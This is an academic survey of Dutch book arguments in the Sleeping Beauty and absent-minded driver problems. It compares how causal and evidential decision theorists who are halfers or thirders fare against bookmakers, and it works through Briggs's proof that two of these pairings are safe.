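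Evidential double-halfing has an advantage over causal thirding that the numbers so far conceal. Suppose that at every exit somebody offers the driver 3/2 to end the trip there. Judged in the bar, always accepting is worth 3/2 and always refusing is worth at most 4/3. The evidential double-halfer makes the same comparison at an exit and accepts. A causal thirder who expects to refuse elsewhere, and otherwise to follow the 2/3 plan, values going on at 8/5, so he refuses. If he expected to accept elsewhere, he would have no reason to refuse here. His pairing permits the better plan but doesn't guide him to it. (The offer of 3/2 is an original example, though Grove and Halpern's driver faces a similar offer of 4/3.)

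### A causal halfer and the coin he won't toss

A causal double-halfer who expects to continue with probability c has credence 1 − c/2 that he is at the first exit. Continuing now is worth (1 − c/2)(4 − 3c) + c/2 to him, and exiting is worth 2c. If he expects to follow the best plan, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he wants to continue for certain. The two acts are equally good when

4 − 6.5c + 1.5c² = 0

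The relevant solution is c = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743, which Schwarz gives as the cut-off between continuing and exiting. A driver who followed this plan would get about 1.32 on average, slightly less than the best plan gives him.

Whether he would toss such a coin depends on how he values it. If he assumes that it will send him onward at the present exit with its stated probability, then tossing it is as good as either pure act and he can settle at 0.743. But a halfer who instead uses p/(2 − p) for the first exit, as Schwarz does, finds every genuine coin worse than the better of the two pure acts. Schwarz shows this in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* with simpler payoffs, on which only getting home has any value. Whatever coin the driver expects to use, he would rather exit for certain or continue for certain, and once he decides to do either, he prefers something else.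 Most unstable decisions become stable when the agent can randomise, but on this version of causal halfing the driver's decision does not, and 0.743 is only the degree of confidence at which the pure acts tie.

The table gives the results for all the pairings. The last column gives each plan's value as judged from the bar, 4p − 3p². The values for plans other than 2/3 were calculated for this report.

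| Pairing | Probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Evidential, double-halfing | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Evidential, thirding, credence varies with p | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Evidential, thirding, credence fixed | 4/9 | 1.185 |
| Causal, double-halfing | 0.743, if he can settle | 1.316 |

The 2008 draft presented the driver as an argument for halfing. Schwarz's 2015 paper treats the four combinations of halfing or thirding with causal or evidential decision theory separately, and finds that each leads to a different solution. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both arrive at 2/3, but the evidential halfer strictly prefers a coin with that probability, while the causal thirder is merely content with it. Only these two can keep to the plan made in the bar. This supports pairing thirding with causal decision theory and halfing with evidential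 decision theory.

### Poor plans and certain losses

None of the drivers in the table faces a certain loss. Even the one who continues with probability 4/9 gets home about a quarter of the time. His plan is worse only because another has a higher average payoff, whereas a Dutch book must leave the agent worse off however the trip ends.

Piccione and Rubinstein blur the distinction when they warn that a Z-consistent agent is open to "a sort of 'money pump'". Their example has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one decision point if chance goes left and two if it goes right. At each point the agent accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on left and loses $1 on right. Overall, the agent gains $1.10 or loses $2, each with probability 1/2, so it loses money on average but comes out ahead half the time. The example also doesn't count against Z-consistent beliefs alone, since an evidential agent with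 the same beliefs would foresee losing $2 on right and refuse the bet.

Somebody has to trade with the driver both before and during the trip to turn his change of mind into a certain loss. In the 2008 draft, Schwarz sketches a scheme for charging him to switch coins. In the bar, an evidential thirder who holds the 0.53 coin will pay a little to exchange it for the 2/3 coin, and at an exit he will pay a little to change back. Wherever he ends up, he has his original coin and has paid two fees. The details need some care, because a driver who finds the 0.53 coin already in his pocket at the second exit can work out which exit it is.

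## Bets offered to Sleeping Beauty (2002 to 2008)

A bookmaker can exploit Sleeping Beauty more easily than the absent-minded driver because he can offer her bets on Sunday and again whenever she wakes. In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) used these occasions to build a Dutch book against halfers. He granted that the argument for 1/2 looks stronger at first sight, but offered the Dutch book as a reason to prefer 1/3.

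On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 if the coin landed heads. If Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 throughout and she bets in line with it, she regards each ticket as fair. The table gives her net gain or loss from each.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15 | +$15 |
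| Monday | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

If the coin landed tails and she bought the second ticket only once, she would finish $5 ahead. The extra sale on Tuesday turns that gain into a loss. She is indifferent to bets that are exactly fair, so the bookmaker can add a few cents to each payoff to make her want them all and still profit.

A Beauty who bets at a thirder's odds avoids a sure loss. She asks to win $20 on heads for each $10 she would lose at a tails awakening, so, counting her Sunday bet, she gains $5 on heads and loses $5 on tails. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006) reject Hitchcock's conclusion, but they show in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that changing the stakes doesn't help the bookmaker. Suppose her Sunday bet loses y on heads and wins y on tails, and she then loses x at each tails awakening and wins 2x on heads. Her total is 2x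 − y on heads and y − 2x on tails. These sum to zero, so they can't both be negative.

### The bookmaker who sleeps too

Hitchcock had to make sure the bookmaker does not profit from knowing what day it is. In his version, the bookmaker places the Sunday bet, goes to sleep when Beauty does, and wakes under the same conditions, with the same loss of memory. When he wakes, he doesn't know whether this is the first awakening or he has already sold her a second ticket. He must therefore make the same offer every time.

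Under this arrangement, the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty, and the offer of a bet doesn't reveal what day it is. But she still buys one waking ticket if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Most of the criticism of Hitchcock's argument concerns how she should take this difference into account.

### Arntzenius's escape for evidential halfers

*Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (Arntzenius 2002) had anticipated a version of the Dutch book and noted that a halfer accepts the waking bet only if she is also a causal decision theorist. Arntzenius compared Beauty's two awakenings to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

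For an evidential halfer, accepting Hitchcock's waking ticket goes with a loss of $20 on tails, since she expects to accept both times. Its expected value is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5

Refusing goes with refusing both times and is worth nothing, so she declines. She still has her Sunday ticket, which is a fair bet.

A causal halfer counts only the present ticket, so the difference that accepting makes is

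½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

To make her strictly prefer the bet, let the bookmaker add a small amount ε to each payoff. The causal halfer then gains ε by accepting, while the evidential halfer values acceptance at −5 + 3ε/2 and still refuses. (Briggs prints these figures as 3ε and −10 + 3ε, but the slips don't affect either verdict.)

Causal and evidential thirders also decline the original ticket, which is worth about −$3.33 to a causal thirder and −$10 to an evidential one. So of the four, only the causal halfer is vulnerable to Hitchcock's Dutch book. This gives causal decision theorists a reason to be thirders, but an evidential halfer can ignore it.

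### Halpern's book against thirders

Thirders also seem to have a weakness, because Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although she doesn't expect to learn anything about the coin. *Bayesian Beauty* points out that thirders' apparent immunity to Dutch books seems to conflict with a well-known result published by Teller in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. According to that result, only an agent who plans to update by conditionalization is safe from Dutch books made up of bets placed at different times.

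Joseph Halpern (2006), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, tries to turn the predictable change into a loss. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. When she wakes, the bookmaker offers her a $20 ticket that pays $30 on tails, which is fair if her credence in tails is 2/3. If she makes each bet once, she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (she wins $15 and loses $20) or tails (she loses $15 and wins $10).

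The difficulty is how often she makes the second bet. Briggs treats it as an ordinary bet and argues, following Hitchcock, that the bookmaker can be sure of winning only if he deceives her. If he sells the ticket at both tails awakenings, she wins $20 on the two tickets and finishes $5 ahead on tails. If he sells it only on Monday and she knows this, her credence in heads is 1/2 when he makes the offer, which makes the ticket worth

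½ × (−20) + ½ × 10 = −5

and she turns it down. The bookmaker needs her to believe that he makes the offer at every awakening when in fact he comes only on Monday.

Halpern's own terms are different and involve no deception, since Beauty knows them in advance. The bookmaker offers the second ticket at every awakening, but on tails he charges her and pays her only once, even if she accepts twice. Whether she accepts depends on her decision theory, which Halpern doesn't consider when he discusses these bets.

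A causal thirder who expects to accept at any other awakening gains nothing by accepting now if the coin landed tails, because the bet is in force whatever she does. If it landed heads, accepting costs her $20. The offer is therefore worth −$6.67 to her, and she cannot settle on a plan of accepting it. For an evidential thirder, accepting goes with a single gain of $10 on tails and a loss of $20 on heads, which is exactly fair given her credences. If a few cents are added, she accepts and loses for certain. (These calculations are original to this report.) Halpern's scheme is a fair Dutch book against evidential thirders, much like the one Briggs later constructed from ordinary bets, but it does not work against causal thirders.

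Halpern favours halfing, but his main point about betting is that the Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't determine which bets should count. Suppose Beauty wins $1 at every awakening at which she names the side the coin landed on. Always saying "tails" earns her $1 on average and always saying "heads" earns 50 cents, so she should say "tails" even if she thinks the two equally likely. If the $1 is instead for the whole trial, split into 50 cents for each correct answer on tails, she has no reason to prefer either.

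In a third game, Beauty gets only one offer per trial, and on tails an adversary chooses the awakening at which she gets it. Halpern thinks this game may suit someone who wants to be right "now", whenever that is. An experimenter must therefore choose a game before inferring Beauty's credence from her answers, and that choice closely resembles the original dispute about whether to count awakenings or trials.

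### Telling Beauty that it is Monday

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, also saw serious reasons to doubt Hitchcock's argument and looked for a Dutch book that avoids them. Their bookmaker bets with Beauty on Sunday and again after she learns that it is Monday. On Sunday, a Lewisian halfer's credence in heads is 1/2, and it rises to 2/3 once she knows that it is Monday. The stakes below are an original illustration, chosen to match Hitchcock's as closely as possible.

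| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday, after she learns the day | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She considers the second bet fair, since two-thirds of $10 equals one-third of $20. Evidential decision theory can't help her this time, because the bookmaker makes this offer only once and her choice is therefore not evidence about another bet.

After learning that it is Monday, a double-halfer still has credence 1/2 in heads, and a thirder now has the same credence. Both value the Monday bet at ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20), or −$5, and refuse it. Draper and Pust present their Dutch book as an argument for 1/3, but it rules out only Lewis's version of the halfer position. Conitzer notes that double-halfers escape it, and Briggs takes it as a reason for halfers to abandon Lewis's rule.

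The Lewisian halfer is punished for a predictable change of credence and the thirder is not, because they know different things when they bet. According to *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015), the halfer's change is arguably the more serious fault, because she knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3. A thirder has credence 1/3 only while she doesn't know the day, so the bookmaker would have to deceive her to exploit the change in the same way.

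This makes Draper and Pust's bets a cleaner test of belief than Hitchcock's. When Beauty has only one position in each possible world, the odds she accepts reveal her credence under either decision theory. The drawback is that halfers and thirders disagree about her credence before she learns the day, when she may have two positions in the same world.

### Forged notes and imaginary offers

Bradley and Leitgeb accept that Beauty must bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3 to avoid Hitchcock's Dutch book, but they deny that this gives her any reason to have that credence. Philosophers already knew of cases in which a sensible person's bets don't match her credences, for instance because the bookmaker knows more than she does or because an extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer. Bradley and Leitgeb propose another kind, in which the existence or size of a bet depends on the event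 being bet on.

Their first example involves forged money. After a fair coin toss, a bookmaker offers you an even bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, someone has secretly replaced your notes and the bookmaker's with perfect forgeries. You should refuse the bet, because you can lose real money but win only worthless paper. Your credence in heads should still be 1/2, because the offer looks the same whichever way the coin landed.

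The second example is closer to Beauty's situation. You seem to receive two offers, one after the other, of an even bet on heads. If the coin landed tails, both are real. If it landed heads, one is real and you hallucinate the other, and you can't tell which is which. Your credence in heads is again 1/2, so there are four equally likely possibilities for the present offer. With a stake of s, two of them lose you s, one wins you s, and one has no effect. Accepting is therefore worth

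¼ × (−s) + ¼ × (−s) + ¼ × s + ¼ × 0 = −s/4

Bradley and Leitgeb then replace the hallucination with sleep and add amnesia, which gives the Sleeping Beauty problem. The Monday bet is fair, and the Tuesday bet exists only if Beauty will lose it. She adds the two values, gets a negative number and refuses, while her credence in heads remains 1/2. On this view, we can't infer someone's credence from the odds at which she should bet if the bet's size or existence depends on the outcome and she can't tell which sort of bet she is being offered.

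Draper and Pust call this criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, and one might resist it at two points. The first is the final step, which adds the results for Monday and Tuesday. That sum gives the value of accepting the bet every time, which is what an evidential reasoner considers, as does Beauty when she plans on Sunday. A causal halfer considers only the present bet and finds it exactly fair. Bradley and Leitgeb's argument that any halfer should refuse the bet therefore works only for evidential halfers.

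The other is the change from hallucination to sleep. Someone who may be hallucinating has two apparent offers however the coin landed, so halfers and thirders agree that her credence in heads is 1/2. If she learned that the present offer was real, three equally likely possibilities would remain, only one of them with heads, and her credence would fall to 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb challenge Hitchcock to find some information that Beauty has and the hallucinator lacks, and a thirder can answer that Beauty already knows any offer she receives is real. The argument then returns from bets to evidence, since a halfer will reply that Beauty could never have experienced a heads awakening on Tuesday, so she learns nothing from not being in one.

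### Schwarz's defence of the causal halfer

In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz (2008) rejects the idea that Beauty's credences and betting odds differ. He thinks she should follow causal decision theory and, if she is a halfer, accept the waking bets and the certain loss that comes with them.

His argument starts with a game in which two people each have a closed box. The boxes contain $60 each if a fair coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A player who opens her box keeps any money in it. If the boxes are empty, she pays $40 for opening her own and another $40 if the other player opens hers. The table gives her expected payoff.

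| | Other player opens | Other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She opens | −$10 | +$10 |
| She doesn't | −$20 | $0 |

Whatever the other player does, she is $10 better off if she opens her box. But if the other player is her clone, who can be expected to choose as she does, she has an expected loss of $10 if she opens the box and no loss if she leaves it shut. She should therefore open it according to causal decision theory, but not according to evidential decision theory.

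Schwarz then adds a bet that makes the loss certain. Before choosing, the player can pay $65 for a ticket that pays $140 if the coin landed tails. The ticket is worth $70 on average, so it is a good buy under either theory. But a causal decision theorist who buys it and plays with her clone loses $5 however the coin landed. On heads she gains $60 from the box and loses $65 on the ticket, and on tails she gains $75 on the ticket and pays $80. Two evidential players who buy it gain $5 each on average.

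Schwarz denies that this makes the causal player irrational. Given that her clone opens the other box, she would lose $15 on average by keeping hers shut, so opening it is the best she can do. She does worse than the evidential player because her partner is also a causal reasoner, much as a causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem does worse because the opaque box is empty. With an evidential partner, she would gain $15 on average.

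At each awakening, the bookmaker offers Beauty a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Her two awakenings correspond to the two players, and the payoffs are the same as in the table. A causal halfer buys the ticket whenever she wakes. If she also took the $65 bet on Sunday, she loses $5 however the coin lands. An evidential halfer declines the tickets.

A reader objected in the comments that the clones are separate people who needn't care about each other's winnings, whereas Beauty is betting her own money. Schwarz replied that the table already includes her losses from both days. The reader accepted this but still did not accept causal decision theory. The reader also said the case resembled the absent-minded driver, in that on Sunday a plan to bet at every awakening is plainly worse than a plan never to bet.

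The comparison with the clones shows that a certain loss need not be a sign of bad beliefs. The causal player loses even though nobody would suggest that her credence of 1/2 in heads is wrong. But the comparison doesn't fully justify the causal halfer's beliefs. With the clones, there are two players whether the coin lands heads or tails, so a thirder also has credence 1/2 and loses in the same way. In Beauty's case, a causal thirder refuses the waking tickets and avoids the loss. A causal decision theorist who is undecided between the two rules for belief therefore still has a practical reason to prefer thirding, even if a committed halfer makes no mistake when she bets.

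### What the price of a ticket reveals

Bradley and Leitgeb think that Hitchcock's Dutch book fails to refute halfers because Beauty's bets are a poor guide to her beliefs. Schwarz agrees that it fails, but thinks that if Beauty follows causal decision theory, her bets are a good guide to her beliefs. Schwarz argues instead that losing money on these bets doesn't show that the beliefs are irrational.

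An observer who doesn't know Beauty's decision theory can't tell a causal thirder from an evidential halfer, since both will pay up to $33.33 on waking for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. *Bayesian Beauty* reports that philosophers now often accept that halfers should not bet at the odds that match their beliefs.

*The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) revisits the case for thirding, using bets sized by the Kelly criterion, a rule for staking the fraction of one's wealth that gives the highest expected growth rate. According to the paper, a thirder who follows this rule maximises the expected growth of her wealth, while a halfer is open to Dutch books in similar circumstances.

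An original example shows what this adds. Suppose Beauty can stake a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds whenever she wakes. On tails she multiplies her wealth by 1 + f twice, and on heads she multiplies it by 1 − f once. Judged on Sunday, her expected growth is

½ log(1 − f) + ½ × 2 log(1 + f)

which is highest when f is 1/3. A thirder who considers only the present bet gives the two logarithms weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and also stakes a third of her wealth. A halfer who considers only the present bet weights them equally and stakes nothing. But a halfer who takes her present stake as evidence of what she stakes at the other tails awakening uses the Sunday formula, so she too stakes a third.

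## Briggs's proof that two pairings are safe (2010)

Hitchcock's Dutch book exploits causal halfers. Briggs built a matching one against evidential thirders, then proved that no bets of this kind can exploit causal thirders or evidential halfers. The argument was first a chapter of Briggs's 2009 thesis and was published in 2010 as "Putting a Value on Beauty".

On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening, he offers her a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. The table gives the results if she accepts every bet.

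| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday | −$20 | +$5 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

To make her want the bets, the bookmaker adds a tiny amount ε to each payoff, except Sunday's win on heads, which gets 2ε. She then loses 5 − 3ε whichever way the coin lands.

An evidential thirder accepts them all. When she wakes, her credence in tails is 2/3, and she expects that if she accepts now, she accepts on both tails days and wins 10 + 2ε. The waking bet is therefore worth

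(1/3)(−20 + ε) + (2/3)(10 + 2ε) = 5ε/3

Refusing is worth nothing, so she accepts. (The thesis prints 3ε, which is also positive, so the slip doesn't matter.)

Briggs doesn't apply these bets to the other three agents, but all three would refuse the waking bet. Ignoring ε, it is worth −$3.33 to a causal thirder, −$5 to an evidential double-halfer and −$7.50 to a causal double-halfer.

The loss comes from the waking bet, since the Sunday bet breaks even on average. Judged on Sunday, a plan to accept the waking bet at every awakening loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, an average loss of $5. Adding the Sunday bet evens out the two results, so she loses $5 for certain. She is safe only if her odds on waking agree with her valuation on Sunday.

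### Thirder odds

Briggs makes this precise by describing a way of betting without saying what the bettor believes. Suppose a bet pays X(W) at every position in world W, where X(W) is negative if the bet loses. As before, N(W) is the number of positions in W that fit the agent's evidence. P(W) is her probability for W after she has ruled out any worlds that her evidence excludes, but before she gives any weight to the number of positions. She bets at thirder odds if she accepts a bet exactly when

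the sum over all worlds W of P(W) × N(W) × X(W) is greater than 0

She bets at halfer odds if she uses the same test without N(W).

These odds are named after the thirder's credences, but one can also understand them without credences on waking. N(W) × X(W) is what the agent collects in W if she accepts at every position. In Beauty's case, the sum is therefore the value, judged on Sunday, of a plan to accept every time.

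A causal thirder bets at these odds. For her, the difference in expected value between accepting and refusing is the sum, over all worlds, of the present payoff, X(W), times her credence in W. Her credence in W is P(W) × N(W), divided by a positive number that is the same for every world. Dividing by that number can't change whether the sum is above zero, so her test for accepting a bet is the same as the test for thirder odds.

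An evidential double-halfer arrives at the same test by different reasoning. Her credence in W is P(W). But if she is in W and accepts now, she also accepts at the other N(W) − 1 positions, so the total in W if she accepts is N(W) × X(W). Weighting these totals by her credences gives the same sum.

The table extends the calculation to the crossed pairings.

| Pairing | Factor from belief | Factor from choice | Weight on X(W) |
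|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | N(W) | 1 | P(W) × N(W) |
| Evidential, double-halfing | 1 | N(W) | P(W) × N(W) |
| Causal, double-halfing | 1 | 1 | P(W) |
| Evidential, thirding | N(W) | N(W) | P(W) × N(W)² |

The crossed pairings do worse as the number of positions grows. If tails brought ten awakenings, Beauty should require a $10 win on heads for each dollar she would lose at a tails awakening. A causal halfer would accept $1, while an evidential thirder would require $100.

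### Why an agent who bets at these odds is safe

To prove that thirder odds are safe, Briggs compares the agent with an imaginary one who has the same probabilities for worlds but bets only once in each world, at halfer odds. Briggs aims to show that a Dutch book against the real agent could be turned into one against the imaginary agent.

Take a bet that the real agent accepts, and a group of worlds A in which it always pays the same amount at each position. Briggs multiplies that amount by the average number of positions in A:

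C(A) = [the sum of P(W) × N(W) over the worlds in A] ÷ P(A)

The imaginary agent receives this larger or smaller payoff once. Her expected winnings, summed over all the groups, equal the real agent's, so she accepts too. An average is never above the largest number that goes into it. So whether the real agent wins or loses in A, she does at least as well as the imaginary agent in some world in A. Briggs concludes that if the real agent faced a sure loss, the imaginary one would too.

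Scaling the payoff in each world separately simplifies this step. If the imaginary agent's bet pays N(W) × X(W) in world W, the two agents win and lose the same amounts in every world, so a Dutch book against one is also a Dutch book against the other.

Briggs then appeals to Teller's 1973 theorem to show that the imaginary agent is safe as long as she updates by conditionalization. This result is the converse of the one that *Bayesian Beauty* credits to Teller, and its proof is short. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive facts, and will then accept only bets with a positive expected value given that fact. Before she learns it, the expected value of the later bets is the average of those positive values, weighted by the probability of learning each fact. That average is positive, and so is the expected value of any bet she accepts at the start. Her bets therefore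 have a positive total expected value, which would be impossible if they lost money in every world, so she can't be sure to lose.

The comparison with an imaginary agent also explains how thirders can be safe although they seem to violate conditionalization. A causal thirder places the same bets, world by world, as an agent who conditionalizes and bets once. Her credence in heads falls when she wakes because she starts to count positions, and this makes up for her betting more often if the coin lands tails.

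A similar proof works for bets that are fractions of Beauty's wealth, where gains multiply instead of adding up. In *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a thirder accepts a waking bet only if the factor by which it multiplies her wealth on heads, times the square of the factor on tails, is greater than 1. She accepts a Sunday bet only if the product of its heads and tails factors is greater than 1. If she were sure to lose, her overall factors on heads and on tails would both be below 1, and so would their product. But that product equals the waking bet's quantity times the Sunday bet's, and both are greater than 1, so she cannot be sure to lose.

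The paper also gives a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it on heads. Each time she wakes, she takes a bet that raises her wealth by half on heads and costs her slightly less than a third of it on tails. Together, the bets lose her a little on heads and about a ninth of her wealth on tails. The halfer in this example considers only the present bet. An evidential halfer would square the factor by which the waking bet shrinks her wealth on tails, as the thirder does, and refuse the bet, so the paper's proof covers both of Briggs's safe pairings.

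### What the proof assumes

Briggs assumes that the agent is certain to bet the same way at all the positions within a world that she can't tell apart, because her beliefs, desires and method of deciding are the same at each. This assumption excludes an agent who tosses a separate coin at each position, as the absent-minded driver does.

The assumption matters mainly for evidential reasoners. Suppose an evidential double-halfer thinks that accepting now makes it only 80 percentage points more likely that she accepts on the other tails day. She will then accept $1.80 on heads for each dollar she risks at a tails awakening, when she should ask for $2. Let the bookmaker offer her a Sunday bet that loses $1.95 on heads and wins $1.95 on tails, followed by waking bets that win $1.90 on heads and lose $1 on tails. If she does in fact accept both times on tails, she loses 5 cents whichever way the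 coin lands. (This example is original.)

A causal reasoner's odds don't depend on how well her choices match. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfing and draws on Briggs, argues that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem. It describes a causal Beauty as someone who believes that her other self may make any choice. But Briggs's causal Beauty can be certain that she bets the same way on both days, since the other day's bet cancels out of her calculation.

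Briggs also assumes that accepting a bet gives the agent no evidence about whether she will win it. This excludes bets on her own actions, such as a bet that she will turn down the next offer. It also excludes bets on what a predictor has predicted about her, since her choice would be evidence about the prediction. Briggs sets these cases aside because they cause trouble for any Dutch book argument.

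Accepting must have no side effects either, so the agent gains or loses only what the bet pays. Briggs treats this as part of what makes something a bet. This requirement again excludes the driver, because he can't make a second choice if he takes the first exit. The proof also doesn't cover Halpern's ticket, which pays once per trial even if Beauty accepts twice, because the value of accepting it now depends on whether she accepts it on another day.

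Conitzer points out that the proof also assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening, which Briggs doesn't list as an assumption. The short proof for conditionalizers needs this because it requires her to learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive facts. If she sees something red on one day and something blue on the other when the coin lands tails, then "I see red at some awakening" and "I see blue at some awakening" are both true in the same tails world, so they aren't mutually exclusive. Conitzer uses this gap to construct a Dutch book against evidential reasoners.

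Causal thirders don't need the extra assumption. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives three conditions under which they are safe. Beauty must know from the start which bets she will be offered in which circumstances, and must not forget this. Her bets must not affect her later awakenings or the results of other bets. The offer must be the same at any two awakenings she can't tell apart. These conditions allow her to see different things on different days. She gives every awakening in a world the full probability of that world, so adding up her bets over everything she might see still gives the value of the whole plan as judged on Sunday.

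### Scores for accuracy

Briggs supports the same two pairings with an argument that involves no money. A scoring rule measures how far a credence is from the truth. The best-known example, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. If Beauty has credence c in heads, her score is (1 − c)² on heads and c² on tails.

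Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton suggested in 2005 that Beauty should choose the credence with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from objective chances. Briggs replaces the chances with the agent's own probabilities for possible worlds, because the agent may not know the chances or may have better evidence than they provide, such as an oracle's report of how a chance event will turn out.

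There are still two ways to treat the extra awakening on tails. One can add the inaccuracy at both awakenings or take the average:

Expected total: ½(1 − c)² + ½ × 2c², which is lowest at c = 1/3

Expected average: ½(1 − c)² + ½c², which is lowest at c = 1/2

The expected total is 0.333 for a thirder and 0.375 for a halfer. The expected average is 0.278 for a thirder and 0.25 for a halfer. Briggs proves that, in general, the Thirder Rule minimizes the expected total and the Halfer Rule minimizes the expected average.

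Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should use the total. An inaccurate belief at one awakening doesn't cause an inaccurate belief at the other, so each awakening should count equally. The average would give each of the two tails awakenings only half as much weight, and Beauty would have an incentive to report too low a credence in tails. Briggs argues that evidential decision theorists should use the average, because they treat a belief at one awakening as decisive evidence of the same belief at the other. The total would then count the inaccuracy on tails twice, giving Beauty an incentive to report too high a credence in tails.

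This argument is weaker than the Dutch books. Whether a credence of 1/2 in tails is too low, or 2/3 too high, depends on whether the thirder or the halfer is right, so the case for each measure relies on the credence it is supposed to support. A causal halfer can also point out that when she wakes and considers only her present belief, a credence of 1/2 minimizes her expected inaccuracy by her own credences, so she has no reason to change her mind. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, by contrast, she loses money whatever she thinks about the right measure of accuracy.

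### Technicolor Beauty

Briggs's proof does not favor either of the two safe pairings, but Briggs thinks thirding has an advantage over halfing. Under a good rule for self-locating belief, adding irrelevant detail to the story should not change one's credence about the coin. Briggs argues that the Halfer Rule fails this test in Technicolor Beauty, a case invented by Michael Titelbaum.

The experiment is the same as before, except that Beauty has a friend on the research team who rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If the result is odd, he makes sure she sees a red piece of paper on Monday and, if she wakes again, a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the colours. Beauty knows all this. There are four possible worlds, each with probability 1/4.

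| | Die lands odd | Die lands even |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Monday red | Monday blue |
| Tails | Monday red, Tuesday blue | Monday blue, Tuesday red |

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red. This rules out the world where the coin lands heads and the die lands even, because there she would see only blue. In each of the three remaining worlds, she sees red exactly once. If she is a double-halfer, she keeps their original ratios, so each world gets 1/3, and her credence in heads is 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees blue. Without the paper, her credence in heads would have been 1/2. The colour seems to give her no information about the coin or the day, yet seeing it lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. A thirder has credence 1/3 in heads with or without the paper.

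Beauty can do this without a friend. Robert Stalnaker suggested to Briggs that Beauty could put a coin in her pocket on Sunday and toss it ten times whenever she wakes. If she wakes twice, the chance of getting the same sequence both times is 1 in 1,024, so the sequence works almost as well as coloured paper. A double-halfer's credence that the researchers' coin landed heads therefore depends on how often she has tossed her own. It is 2/5 after one toss and about 0.3334 after ten (both values are original calculations).

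This happens because a world with two awakenings has two chances to contain any particular experience. When Beauty sees red, she learns that red appears at some awakening, which is certain on tails but has a probability of only 1/2 on heads. Under the Halfer Rule, this is ordinary evidence about the world. Briggs shows that if the probability that an experience occurs somewhere in a world is proportional to the number of awakenings there, conditionalizing on its occurrence gives exactly the thirder's credences. Thirders have already counted the awakenings, so the new detail doesn't change their credences.

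A halfer could reply that the paper is relevant after all because red is more likely to appear at some point on tails, but so is blue, and Beauty knows on Sunday that she will see one or the other. Real awakenings also differ in countless small ways, such as the birdsong outside or an itch, so a double-halfer who takes account of everything she notices will almost always have a credence close to 1/3. Her credence stays at 1/2 only in an idealized experiment in which the two awakenings feel exactly alike.

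According to Conitzer, John Pittard denies that the paper should change a halfer's credence in heads. Conitzer describes one rule that keeps it at 1/2, in which Beauty treats her present awakening as a random choice from all the awakenings in the actual world. Red then has a probability of 1 if the coin lands heads and the die lands odd, but 1/2 in each of the two tails worlds, where she also wakes to blue. The weights are 1/4 for heads and 1/8 for each tails world, which leaves heads at 1/2. But this is Lewis's rule, which is open to Draper and Pust's Dutch book, so a halfer who uses it to ignore the paper loses the protection that double-halfing gave her.

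Briggs thinks that this instability also counts against evidential decision theory, since evidential reasoners who take Dutch books and accuracy scores seriously have to be halfers. Briggs calls this a weak reason to prefer causal decision theory, because people are rarely unsure which of several indistinguishable positions they occupy. (The introduction to the chapter says that it favours evidential decision theory, but this is a slip, and the chapter's conclusion has it the right way round.)

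### Odds or beliefs?

Since the two safe pairings lead to the same bets, Briggs's proof gives only conditional advice about belief. A causal decision theorist who wants to avoid Dutch books should be a thirder, and an evidential one should be a double-halfer. Someone undecided about Newcomb's problem learns what odds to bet at, but not how likely the coin is to have landed heads.

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory tech report* describes Briggs as arguing that "SIA-type decision making is correct". This is right about the betting odds, since both safe pairings bet as a causal thirder does, but it doesn't mean everyone should have a thirder's beliefs. Armstrong looks for the right decision without settling the credences.

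Briggs wants the result to bear on belief as well, and admits that this mixes practical with epistemic rationality. Briggs responds that the usual arguments for probabilistic beliefs also mix the two. Ordinary Dutch book arguments assume that beliefs should not lead to a foreseeable loss, and other arguments start from requirements on an agent's preferences.

I don't find the comparison entirely reassuring. If someone's credences in rain and no rain add up to more than 1, a bookmaker can exploit her whether she is a causal or an evidential reasoner, because she has only one position in each world. The ordinary argument therefore puts the same constraint on everyone's credences. On Briggs's argument, two people with the same evidence should have different credences about the same coin because they disagree about how to choose. Some philosophers deny that beliefs should depend on decision theory.

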